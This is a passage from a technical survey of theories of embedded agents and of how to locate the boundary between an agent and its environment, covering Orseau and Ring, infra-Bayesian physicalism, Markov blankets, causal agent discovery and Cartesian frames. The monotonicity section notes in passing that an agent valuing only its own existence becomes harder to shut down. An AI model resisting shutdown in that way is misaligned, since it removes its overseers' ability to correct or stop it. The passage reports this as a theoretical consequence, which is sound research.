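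The result rules out an agent that does at least as well as every other agent in every environment, but it doesn't rule out an agent with the best average performance. An environment has to contain some description of a program to single it out. Under a universal prior, an environment that punishes a program whose shortest description is 1,000 bits long would therefore typically have a weight of around $2^{-1000}$. Environments that punish very simple programs can have larger weights, so they can lower those programs' averages more.

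### Code run by the environment

In the space-embedded model, an infinitely fast external device still runs the agent's program. The last stage, which Orseau and Ring call space-time embedding, removes this device, and the environment carries out the agent's computation instead. The programmer no longer sets a time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. The agent can also affect its hardware. For example, a robot vacuum that clears dust from its own cooling fan might compute faster afterwards.

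Orseau and Ring's final definition of the best agent is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

- $\pi_1$ is the agent's initial program, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of programs no longer than $\tilde l$ bits. Without this limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long.
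- $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the environment at step $t$. It includes code, memory and anything else stored there, and may be longer than $\tilde l$ bits.
- $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of these contents before step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence up to and including it.
- $\rho$ is the environment, or the programmers' best model of it. It gives the probability of each possible next content.
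- $u$ is the utility, between 0 and 1, of a sequence of contents.
- $\gamma_t$ is the weight on step $t$. These weights make up the horizon function and add up to 1.
- $V$ is the expected weighted utility from then on.

For example, suppose the utility is 1 while the robot's program stays intact and 0 afterwards, and successive time steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. One initial program stays intact at each step with probability 0.9, and another with probability 0.5. The total weighted expected utility from the second step onwards is about 0.41 for the first program and 0.17 for the second, out of a possible 0.5.

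The equation has no term for a policy that chooses actions. Once the programmers set $\pi_1$, everything that follows comes from $\rho$. Orseau and Ring compare the environment to a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine reads and writes that tape as it does the others.

### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. The agent starts as a square of cells, and the cells around it may be in any state. With $\tilde l=10{,}000$, the programmers can set the cells in a 100 by 100 square.

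The utility is 1 while a critical pattern, which Orseau and Ring call the agent's heart, survives, and 0 afterwards. Suppose the heart is a block of four live cells. Each has three live neighbours, so the block would last forever if nothing disturbed it. But gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the block if they hit it.

Each cell's next state depends only on the cell and its neighbours, so an influence can travel at most one cell per step. If the heart is in the middle of the square, no outside cell can affect it for the first 49 steps. A glider is slower. It moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it needs about 200 steps to cross the 50 cells from the edge. The best initial pattern is the one whose heart survives longest on average over the possible surroundings. Orseau and Ring suggest that this pattern may need to learn about its environment and react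 to it intelligently if the square is large enough.

However, the definition does not require the winning pattern to learn. In the Game of Life, small patterns called eaters can destroy a glider that arrives in the right alignment and then recover their shape. If gliders come only along a few predictable paths, the best pattern might be a heart surrounded by eaters. An intelligent pattern would have an advantage only in surroundings too varied for such fixed defences.

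### What remains of the boundary

The boundary between agent and environment is exact only at the start, when the programmers choose $\tilde l$ bits and everything else is the environment. Orseau and Ring say that the boundary may quickly blur or disappear once the two interact, for example if the heart drifts away from its original cells. They therefore suggest interpreting $\pi_t$ as a window onto whatever part of the environment the utility function uses. This window can cover the whole environment, for instance when the utility function counts all the live cells on the grid.

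The designers still choose the initial program, the utility function and the horizon. The agent's code need not contain the utility function or the horizon, so a pattern can cause the heart to survive without representing survival as a goal.

The definition also avoids the problem of the \$5 and \$10 notes because it compares complete initial programs. Whoever solves the equation tries each one in $\rho$ and selects the one with the highest value. The selected program reasons about itself only as far as that is useful. The comparison treats the initial program as an input to a function, much as AIXI treats its actions, so the programmers are still separate from the world at the first step. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that only the processes that define the initial program, such as programmers, make a genuine choice, and that the programmers are part of the environment too. Their choice then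 also results from the environment's initial conditions.

This framework lets one ask where the agent came from, whereas the standard loop assumes that the agent exists from the first step. One can also ask which part of the computation makes it the same agent over time, and what would count as its death. Orseau and Ring raise these questions without answering them. Where the boundary between agent and environment lies later on is now a matter of interpretation, but the definition still requires someone to specify what to vary at the beginning and what to value afterwards.

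### The objection that the model assumes too little

Wyeth and Hutter grant in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that this model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions. It defines the best program as the one with the best expected consequences, which by itself gives a programmer almost no guidance on how the program should learn or plan.

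Orseau and Ring could reply that the missing assumptions belong in $\rho$. They wanted an equation whose solution would be a real intelligent machine, and that solution ought to depend on physics, the available hardware and the surroundings. They admit that we greatly lack insight into $\rho$, and that for narrow AI their framework might be a step backwards from Russell's, because it hides the interaction loop. The reply is a fair defence of their definition, which states the programmers' problem correctly. But Wyeth and Hutter's objection still holds against the definition as a theory, because AIXI's definition leads to theorems about prediction and learning, while Orseau and Ring's has so far produced little besides the result that no agent is best everywhere.

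More can be proved with additional assumptions. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) require the environment to be able to run any algorithm and to follow the same local rule everywhere, as the Game of Life does. If the input cells of their automaton are exactly the outside cells that affect its internal state over some fixed number of steps, the automaton is equivalent to a policy with memory acting on a partially observable MDP. The standard loop therefore describes one part of a larger computation only when this condition holds.

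Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal that gives such an agent a reason to keep learning. They call it interactivity and define it as

$$K(\text{future behaviour})-K(\text{future behaviour}\mid\text{past behaviour})$$

where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, with the past as an extra input to the program in the second term. A thousand fresh coin tosses score about 0, because the past doesn't help to predict them. A thousand zeros also score about 0, because they were simple to begin with. The score is high only for behaviour that is complex but predictable from the past. An agent's capacity limits the interactivity it can sustain, and more capacity always allows more.

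They also prove that an agent maximising a practical version of this score is suboptimal if it stops learning. This result depends largely on the choice of goal. The practical version measures how much the agent's prediction errors shrink when its predictor keeps learning, compared with when the predictor is frozen, so an agent that stops learning scores 0 by definition. A robot vacuum that maximises the dust it cleans might lose nothing if it stopped learning once it had a good map.

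Lewandowski and colleagues ran experiments in which the agent observed only its own actions. A deep network with ordinary nonlinear units failed to sustain interactivity. A deep linear network sustained it by producing slowly changing waves, and did much better with more layers. They tested continual learning but not embeddedness, since they ran the networks on ordinary computers and don't suggest programming an agent in the Game of Life.

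### Hypotheses about physics and computation

Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) gives the agent's beliefs far more structure than Orseau and Ring do. It begins with how a learner like AIXI describes its world. To predict the percepts of a robot with a camera, a hypothesis needs the laws of physics plus bridge rules, which locate the camera in the universe, turn its physical state into pixels and turn the robot's commands into movements. Kosoy and Appel expect the bridge rules to take more bits to specify than the laws.

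They argue that a few hundred extra bits can cause far more mistakes in practical learners than in Solomonoff's predictor, which would make only a few hundred more. If a robot has to guess a password, each additional binary digit doubles the number of possibilities, so ten more digits multiply them by about a thousand.

Kosoy and Appel have other objections to this kind of learner. Its hypotheses are about pixels, and if someone throws a towel over the camera, every pixel goes black. "When all pixels are black, everything behaves differently" is a short addition to such a hypothesis, so the learner becomes unsure what the world will do while the camera is covered. In a hypothesis about physics, the same exception would need a long description of the camera and towel. The learner also takes its own existence for granted, so it gives no extra weight to a theory that explains how the robot came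 to exist.

A physicalist hypothesis instead jointly describes the state of the physical universe, in whatever terms suit the hypothesis, and the output of every program on a list that includes the agent's own. The agent may be unsure what a program outputs even though mathematics determines the answer. For example, a hypothesis might assign probability 0.9 to a lamp being on if a certain program outputs 1, and 0.2 if it outputs 0.

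Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent applies infra-Bayesianism's worst-case rule to that set. Kosoy argues that an agent inside the universe needs this approach because it can't hold a full description of something larger than itself.

### The bridge transform

The hypothesis about the lamp doesn't specify whether the program is running anywhere, but a mathematical operation called the bridge transform extracts this information. To each possible case, it adds a set $\alpha$ of all the combinations of program outputs that can't be distinguished using the physical state. If $\alpha$ contains both 0 and 1 for some program, the physical state carries no information about that program's output, and Kosoy and Appel say the program is not realised. If $\alpha$ contains only the actual output for that program, the program is realised.

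The transform allows a distribution over these cases only if it passes a test for every possible change to the program outputs. After we make the change and discard each case whose new outputs are not in $\alpha$, what remains must still agree with the original hypothesis. This means that anything about the outputs that can't be inferred from the physical state could have been different.

The test puts a limit on how likely it is that the lamp's program is not running. In any case where it isn't running, the lamp would be in the same state whichever output the program had. The probability of "lamp on, program not running" therefore can't exceed 0.2, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.2. For "lamp off" the limit is 0.1, the smaller of 0.1 and 0.8. The total is at most 0.3. In general, if $\phi(0)$ and $\phi(1)$ are the distributions over physical states for the two outputs, the highest probability that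 the program is not realised is

$$1-d_{TV}(\phi(0),\phi(1))$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Here it is 0.7. If the lamp always displayed the output, the distance would be 1 and the program would certainly be running.

The transform gives only an upper bound on this probability. It can show that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the world might reveal a small detail that depends on the program's output. Kosoy and Appel accept this so that more detailed knowledge of physics can only narrow the agent's uncertainty.

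The transform doesn't work with ordinary probabilities. Kosoy explains that applying it to a single distribution implies that more or less every program is always running. For example, if the agent already knows what $2+2$ is, every physical state is consistent with only that answer, so the universe counts as running the calculation.

### How a physicalist agent chooses

The agent finds itself in the universe by applying the bridge transform to its own source code. If the movements of a robot in the building depend on what the code outputs for a certain history, the code is running on that history. The agent doesn't need a rule for identifying which object it is. A hypothesis may contain no copies of the agent, one copy or several.

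To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the cases in which its code follows that policy on histories that really occur, and calculates the worst expected loss. This requires the agent to be uncertain about its own future behaviour. Kosoy and Appel build that uncertainty into the hypotheses, so their agent avoids the 0/0 that an agent certain of its choice gets when it evaluates taking the \$5 note.

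The loss depends on which computations are running and what they output, not directly on the physical state. An agent that wanted diamonds would need a program that simulates some theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition. Defining the loss this way is a substantial philosophical assumption, but it lets the goal stay the same when the agent changes its theory of physics.

Kosoy and Appel also define the intelligence of source code as the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn from a baseline distribution does at least as well. With base-2 logarithms, code scores 10 if a baseline policy has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing at least as well. The measure depends on the choice of baseline, prior and loss function. They note that there is no obvious physicalist version of AIXI, since the measure isn't defined for an agent that no program can compute.

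Kosoy and Appel's theory treats a sharp boundary between agent and environment as a special case. If a world has such a boundary, they can translate the standard description into theirs, and under certain conditions every policy keeps the same loss. But the theory keeps parts of the separation. It assumes fixed, finite sets of actions and observations, and it identifies the agent with a particular source code, which the agent must have access to. They prove basic properties of the bridge transform, but they don't prove that such an agent learns well. A year after publication, Kosoy reported little progress on the open problems.

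### The monotonicity condition

Because the bound is one-sided, any additional program might be running, and an agent that plans for the worst case has to allow for every harmful computation it can't rule out. If the loss function can increase when more computations run, the agent's calculations in effect replace it with one that can't.

Kosoy explains this with an agent that has only two possible experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Suppose a designer wants the agent to like the green room and to consider the red room worse than not existing. The table gives example losses. The last column replaces each loss with the highest loss among all the cases in which those programs, and possibly others, are running.

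| Experiences that occur | Loss the designer intended | Loss the agent in effect uses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 |
| Green room only | 0 | 0.6 |
| Red room only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent no longer prefers non-existence to the red room, and it is indifferent between seeing only the green room and seeing both. Kosoy and Appel therefore require the loss function to satisfy a monotonicity condition from the start, so that running more computations never increases the loss. The total destruction of the universe is then always the worst outcome, and adding another, disconnected world never makes things worse. For an agent that values only its own experiences, nothing is worse than death, and an extra copy of itself never makes things worse, however miserable the copy is. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down.

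Humans seem to have preferences that violate the condition, since people can imagine fates worse than death. When a reader asked how the framework could then model humans, Kosoy's short answer was that she didn't know. She calls this apparent conflict the strongest objection to the formalism. In the original post, she and Appel consider four responses, from the most plausible to the least:

1. Humans are not perfect physicalists, and evolution gave them no reason to be.
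2. Something is wrong with the formalism.
3. An agent can never be certain that death is the end, so a preference for death over suffering might reflect a belief in some kind of afterlife.
4. We should accept the condition and its consequences.

The first response saves the theory by limiting its scope. If humans are generally intelligent but not physicalist in this sense, the theory describes only one kind of general intelligence. The third explains what people want by revising the beliefs we attribute to them, but someone who rejects any afterlife can still think some lives are worse than no life. For the second, Kosoy and Appel tried a simple repair that keeps only the cases with as few computations running as possible. This breaks the rule that more detailed knowledge can only narrow uncertainty, which they expect would harm the agent's ability to learn. A later post, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian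 Physicalism* (2025), calls monotonicity the biggest limitation of the earlier formulation and gives new definitions that remove it.

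## Methods for finding a boundary instead of assuming one

In Orseau and Ring's theory, the programmers fix the boundary between agent and environment at the first step, and where it lies afterwards is a matter of interpretation. Other researchers have tried to derive a boundary, or at least a test for agents, from a system's statistics, experiments on it, or its behaviour. Cartesian frames instead provide an algebra for moving between boundaries.

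### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two other sets statistically. If $x$ is the state inside, $e$ the state outside and $b$ the state of the blanket, then

$$p(x,e\mid b)=p(x\mid b)\,p(e\mid b).$$

Once we know $b$, learning $e$ doesn't help us predict $x$. Suppose a robot vacuum faces an obstacle ($e$) half the time. Its bumper ($b$) is pressed with probability 0.9 if there is an obstacle and 0.1 if there isn't, and its memory ($x$) records the state of the bumper correctly 80% of the time. Obstacles and recorded presses occur together with probability 0.37, well above the 0.25 we would expect if they were independent. But among the cases where the bumper is pressed, there is an obstacle in 90%, a recorded press in 80%, and both in 72%, which is the product of the two, as independence requires. The bumper is therefore a blanket between the obstacle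 and the memory.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses Markov blankets to define what separates a living thing from its surroundings. He divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside influences the inside, and active states, through which the inside influences the outside. The inside doesn't directly affect the sensory states, and the outside doesn't directly affect the active ones. In a 2013 simulation of interacting particles, he chose a cluster of strongly interconnected particles as the inside, then identified the particles needed to separate it from the rest as its blanket. Researchers using this method have to choose the size of the cluster.

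The inside carries information about the outside. For example, when the vacuum's memory holds a recorded press, the chance of an obstacle is 74%. Friston's free energy principle adds the interpretation that, under certain conditions, the internal states behave as if they encoded beliefs about the outside, and the internal and active states behave as if they kept the sensory states unsurprising.

One objection is that blankets are too common. In a row of ten dominoes, the fifth separates the first four from the last five, since whether the sixth falls depends only on the fifth. Nobody would call the last five dominoes an agent. Friston and colleagues have since distinguished several kinds of things with blankets, including inert and active ones, and they associate apparent agency only with things that can be described as inferring their own actions. This excludes the last five dominoes, which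 never affect the ones before them. But then having a blanket only makes something a candidate, and identifying agents depends mostly on the further conditions.

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued in 2022 that the meaning of "Markov blanket" had changed. In statistics, where Judea Pearl introduced the term, a blanket is a property of a model and tells the modeller which variables can be ignored. Friston's blankets are supposed to be boundaries in the world, and the mathematics doesn't justify that step by itself. Suppose the vacuum's bumper measures force, walls press harder than curtains, and the memory stores the force. A model that describes the bumper only as "pressed" or "not pressed" has no blanket there, because among the presses a high stored force still makes a wall more likely. A model that includes the force measured by the bumper does have one. Maxwell Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel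 and Friston replied that the free energy principle is a way to model physical systems as if they modelled their surroundings, so it doesn't confuse the model with the world. This answers the charge of confusion, but they also give up the claim that blankets reveal boundaries independently of a model.

The technical objections concern when blankets exist and what follows from them. In 2021, Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai showed that papers had used non-equivalent definitions of a blanket, and gave counterexamples to the original mathematical result. Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr treated these as observations about an early formulation, and discussed what the argument requires of the coupling between states. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues then studied simple linear systems and found that the full set of conditions holds only for a narrow range of parameters. A system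 whose inside and outside don't interact directly may still have no blanket in the statistical sense. Conor Heins and Da Costa accepted this and worked out, for one class of systems, when such sparse coupling produces a blanket.

Memory is one reason for the gap. Suppose the result of a coin toss yesterday reached both the robot and the room through the bumper, and both still have a record of it. The bumper's present state contains no trace of the toss. Even given that state, the two records always agree, whereas independent records would agree half the time.

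### A blanket made of ports

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines the blanket in a way that avoids this problem. The agent's state $X_t$ and the environment's state $E_t$ each have a port, a function that extracts the part the other side can register. The agent's next state depends only on its own present state and the environment's port, and the environment's next state depends only on its own present state and the agent's port:

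$$X_{t+1}\perp E_t\mid X_t,\Pi_E(E_t),\qquad E_{t+1}\perp X_t\mid E_t,\Pi_X(X_t)$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and $\Pi_E$ and $\Pi_X$ are the two ports. Shared memories cause no problem here, because each condition takes one side's whole present state, including its records, as known.

This condition is easy to satisfy. The standard loop always meets it, with percepts as one port and actions as the other. So does any division of a system into parts that update separately, if the ports are wide enough to show everything. Fagan therefore selects the ports by optimisation instead of treating the boundary as given, and selects the level of detail for describing the agent's internal states in the same way. The chosen boundary must let outside influences in only through the ports, preserve the distinctions the agent needs for prediction and control, and avoid tracking irrelevant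 information, since erasing it takes energy.

For Fagan, the best description of an agent is the one that maximises two ratios. The first, which he calls "intelligence", is the useful work the agent causes divided by the information it irreversibly processes. The second, which he calls "consciousness" but defines purely as a physical quantity, is the same work divided by the information the agent preserves. Work counts as caused by the agent only if it exceeds what would have happened with a passive boundary.

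However, the two ratios can rank boundaries differently. If one boundary yields 10 units of work with 5 units of information erased and 20 preserved, its ratios of work to erased and preserved information are 2 and 0.5. Another boundary that yields the same work with 10 units erased and 10 preserved has ratios of 1 and 1. Someone then has to decide how to weigh the two ratios. The user also supplies the candidate set of physical variables, and Fagan describes identifying the system as a modelling decision.

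### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test for whether a system is an agent, which a statistical boundary alone doesn't establish. A system counts as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water fails this test, because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider.

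In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse finds the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$ if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and repeat the trial often enough for the mouse to learn this, it switches to choosing left.

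Kenton and colleagues use a causal model with two layers. In their mouse example, the ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which specifies how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism of the choice is the mouse's decision rule. A decision rule indicates an agent if it changes when the mechanisms of later events change.

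Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat only in words, but their algorithm is easy to follow when applied to one. On a cold day, the example has three variables: the switch $D$ (on or off), the change in room temperature $T$, and the occupants' comfort $U$. Their mechanisms are, respectively, the thermostat's wiring, how the appliance responds to the switch, and the temperature the occupants find comfortable.

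1. For every pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold everything else fixed, vary one and check whether the other changes. This gives arrows from $D$ to $T$ and from $T$ to $U$.
2. Replace the heater with a cooler that uses the same switch. An installed thermostat still switches on in the cold, so its wiring doesn't respond. It doesn't respond to a change in the occupants' taste either. The algorithm finds no decision and therefore no agent.
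3. Now include the thermostat's designers, and tell them about each change before they build it. They reverse the wiring for a cooler, and again for occupants who like the cold. The wiring now responds to the mechanisms of both $T$ and $U$.
4. Find out which response reflects a goal. If comfort no longer depends on temperature, the designers stop caring whether the appliance heats or cools, so $T$ matters only as a means. Nothing comes after $U$ in the model, so their response to a change in taste remains. It disappears if the switch is disconnected from the appliance, because no wiring can then affect comfort.
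5. Label $D$ a decision, $U$ the goal it serves, and $T$ an ordinary variable.

Whether the thermostat is an agent therefore depends on whether the user counts the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. A training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy usually isn't, since it no longer changes. They count people as agents partly because people can adapt when told that the consequences of their actions have changed. A language model with fixed weights can do this too. Whether its response counts as a new decision rule or the old rule applied to a new input depends on whether the causal model includes the message as a variable.

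The choice of variables matters even when everyone agrees on the facts. Another of their examples has a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and the correctness of its readings.

| Variables in the model | Labelled a decision | Labelled a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
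| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

All three results reasonably describe the same designer. In the second, the thermometer becomes the decision because the model omits the blueprint through which the designer acted. Kenton and colleagues conclude that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the variables chosen.

The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, one component chooses actions and another predicts their rewards. These count as two agents in a detailed model, because the actor follows the critic's predictions while the critic tries to make them accurate, but as one agent in a coarser model.

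Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm recovers the correct decisions, goals and grouping into agents under five assumptions. Two of these are that agents respond optimally to every change and that only decisions adapt for the sake of their later effects. The second is close to the definition it is meant to support, and without it the algorithm can produce false positives. Another assumption excludes agents that share a goal. If a robot helps a person and both care about exactly the same outcome, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. This puts the boundary in the wrong place, and more data of the same kind wouldn't correct it.

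### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses only observed behaviour, which is useful when experiments on a system's mechanisms aren't possible. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system mechanically and explaining it by beliefs and goals. For example, Newton's laws explain the shape of a falling stone's path, which a desire to reach the ground would not explain.

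Their method compares two collections of hypotheses. A device is a rule that maps past inputs and outputs to the next output. An agent is a goal together with a planner that usually takes one of the best actions for that goal. Each collection assigns a probability to the observed outputs $y$ given the inputs $x$. With equal initial weights,

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

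where $M_g$ is the average over goals and $M_d$ the average over devices.

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, which still allows about $3\times10^{14}$ deterministic rules. An agent tries to reach one particular balloon, so it has four possible goals. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability under each description, so lower is better.

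| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

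The direct route to the balloon gives odds of about 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The inefficient route gives almost 100,000 to 1, because it is longer and a rule that looks only one cell ahead cannot easily produce it. The random walk has a 92% probability of coming from a device, although neither description predicts it well.

The score in the fifth row depends on whether the observer allows an agent to change its goal. The score is 30.30 if goal changes are allowed. If each agent has to keep one goal throughout, it rises to 92.14, and the same path looks as if a device produced it.

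The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps along a corridor towards one balloon, with the other three behind it, and always sees an empty cell ahead. With the formulas from the experiments, this path has a probability of about 1/44 under the agent description and 1/286 under the device description, which favours an agent by 6.5 to 1. If the observer considered 26 balloons instead of four, 25 of them behind the triangle, the same path would be equally probable under both descriptions.

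Orseau and colleagues also describe a version that uses a universal prior over devices. The problem is that a device's program can contain a goal and a planner, so a device can imitate any agent with a fixed number of extra bits. They suggest penalising devices for computing time as well. But agents would not be penalised for the time they spend planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose an extra penalty on complicated goals.

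Kenton and colleagues object that this approach can mistake an accident for a purpose, since it looks only at what a system actually does. They add that a system with a single yes-or-no choice has behaviour too simple for either description to compress. The two methods also disagree about the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Orseau and colleagues say that it invites a goal-based explanation even when it merely reacts to the board, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the trained network on its own generally wouldn't qualify as an agent, because it would keep playing the same way if the rules changed so that the loser won. The right verdict depends on the purpose, since the goal is enough to predict the next move but finding out what the network would do under different rules requires the experiment.

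*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) also does not consider how a system was created. It examines whether a machine's internal states can consistently be interpreted as beliefs in a partially observable decision problem. Even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing hidden states, although these "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

None of this locates a boundary. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" whose inputs and outputs are already known. An observer could apply the test to the robot's processor, the whole robot, and the robot together with its owner, and get a probability of agency for each, but would have to propose these candidates first.

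### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames in 2020 to study the many ways of dividing one world into agent and environment. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presents part of the theory for philosophers. A frame is a decision matrix without probabilities or preferences. It consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of possible states of the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair.

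Suppose that someone can take or leave an umbrella, and that it will either rain or stay dry. There are four possible worlds.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take | umbrella, rain | umbrella, dry |
| Leave | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, dry |

Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, sets out Garrabrant's definition of control. An agent can ensure a set of worlds $S$ if some option leads to a world in $S$ whatever the environment does, and can prevent $S$ if some option never does:

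$$\exists a\,\forall e:\ a\cdot e\in S\qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists a\,\forall e:\ a\cdot e\notin S$$

It controls $S$ if it can do both. Here the agent controls whether it has an umbrella, but not whether it rains.

Observation is also defined in terms of the agent's options. An agent can observe $S$ if, for any two of its options, it has a third that works like the first in worlds where $S$ is true and like the second in worlds where it isn't. This agent can't observe rain, because it has no option that amounts to "take the umbrella if it rains, otherwise leave it". Now suppose it sees a reliable forecast before leaving home.

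| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take | umbrella, rain | umbrella, dry |
| Leave | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, dry |
| Take only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, dry |
| Take only if it stays dry | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, dry |

This agent observes rain. It also gains control over whether its choice matches the weather, because the third option ensures a match and the fourth prevents one. The model needs no separate input channel, because having information means having conditional options.

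If the environment has at least one state, no agent can both observe and control the same thing. For this agent to observe whether it takes the umbrella, it would need an option that works like "leave" whenever it takes the umbrella and like "take" whenever it doesn't, and no such option can exist. The frame therefore determines the line between what an agent observes and what it controls, without an extra assumption about channels.

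Several operations turn one frame into another. If the agent with the forecast commits to ignoring it, the last two options disappear, which leaves the first table. Garrabrant and colleagues use the term "additive subagent" for an agent that faces the same environment with fewer options.

Another operation moves part of the agent's choice into the environment. For example, the agent with the forecast in effect chooses both what to do if it rains and what to do if it stays dry, but a spouse could make the second choice instead.

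| | Rain | Dry, spouse says take | Dry, spouse says leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take if it rains | umbrella, rain | umbrella, dry | no umbrella, dry |
| Leave if it rains | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, dry | no umbrella, dry |

The remaining agent no longer controls whether it has the umbrella, but it can still ensure that it is never caught in the rain without one. The four worlds are the same, and only the spouse's choice has become part of the environment. Garrabrant and colleagues call the remaining agent a multiplicative subagent, like one member of a team. They prove that every subagent in their theory comes from a commitment followed by a division of this kind, although either step may change nothing.

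Differences between frames can also disappear when the worlds are described more coarsely. If all that matters is whether the person gets wet, three of the four worlds count as "not wet". Taking the umbrella is then equivalent to taking it only if it rains, and leaving it is equivalent to taking it only if it doesn't rain. Once duplicate rows are removed, the frames with and without the forecast are identical, so the forecast is of no use to this agent.

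The theory places few restrictions on the choice of frame. Swapping a frame's rows and columns makes the weather the agent and the person the environment. Moving the weather to the agent's side produces an agent that controls the rain. The mathematics allows this because the theory assumes that the agent can choose freely among its options. To reject that frame, we need evidence from outside the theory that people don't choose the weather.

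### Discovering boundaries and comparing them

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the user still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov blankets | Variables and their joint statistics or dynamics | Sets of variables that separate an inside from an outside | Variables, level of detail, and which blanket matters |
| Causal discovery | Variables and experiments on their mechanisms | Decisions, goals and their grouping into agents | Variables, and whether to count the creation process |
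| Agents and devices | One system's inputs and outputs | The probability that it is an agent | The system, the list of goals and the class of devices |
| Cartesian frames | Possible worlds, options and environment states | What the agent controls and observes, and how frames are related | The frame itself |

Of these methods, causal discovery can best be said to discover something, because an experiment can show that the user is wrong. Someone who believes that an installed thermostat is an agent can swap the heater for a cooler and see that the thermostat fails to adapt. But the user has to separate the variables before running the experiment. Markov blankets also produce candidate boundaries that nobody proposed, but usually so many that the user needs a second criterion to choose among them. Fagan's optimisation provides such a criterion and ranks the candidates. The comparison of agents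 with devices scores one candidate at a time. Cartesian frames neither rank nor score candidates, and are most useful for working out what follows from a boundary once someone has chosen it.

The first two methods could be combined by using blankets to find candidate boundaries and interventions to test which of them enclose something that adapts. This would leave less to the user's judgement, although the user would still have to choose the variables first.

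All four methods look for a division or start from one, so they offer little evidence on whether a theory of intelligence needs a boundary. Alex Flint's definition of an optimising system, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, addresses that question more directly. Flint defines such a system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. Kenton and colleagues see a gap in this definition because it doesn't specify which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. For someone who doubts that the division is necessary, this is an advantage, because the definition identifies optimisation without first finding an agent. Someone still has to draw a boundary around the optimising system as a whole and specify which configurations count as targets.

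## The argument that the boundary is a human convenience

All the methods for finding a boundary leave some choice to the user. One possible explanation is that the boundary reflects how people describe the world, and that general intelligence doesn't require one. Arjonilla and Kobayashi (2019) make this argument in *The Anthropocentrism of Intelligence*, a technical report from Shizuoka University. They suggest that artificial general intelligence remains elusive because researchers assume that all intelligence resembles the human kind. They reject the assumptions that intelligence needs language, that it needs internal representations of the world, and that it belongs to an agent with a boundary.

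### Premises and conclusion

The slides of Arjonilla and Kobayashi give the case against the boundary in a few short lines. Written out in full, with an unstated fourth premise added, the argument is:

1. Thinking in terms of agents is a natural way for people to deal with their environment.
2. People set the boundaries of agents artificially.
3. For some intelligent systems, nobody can set such a boundary.
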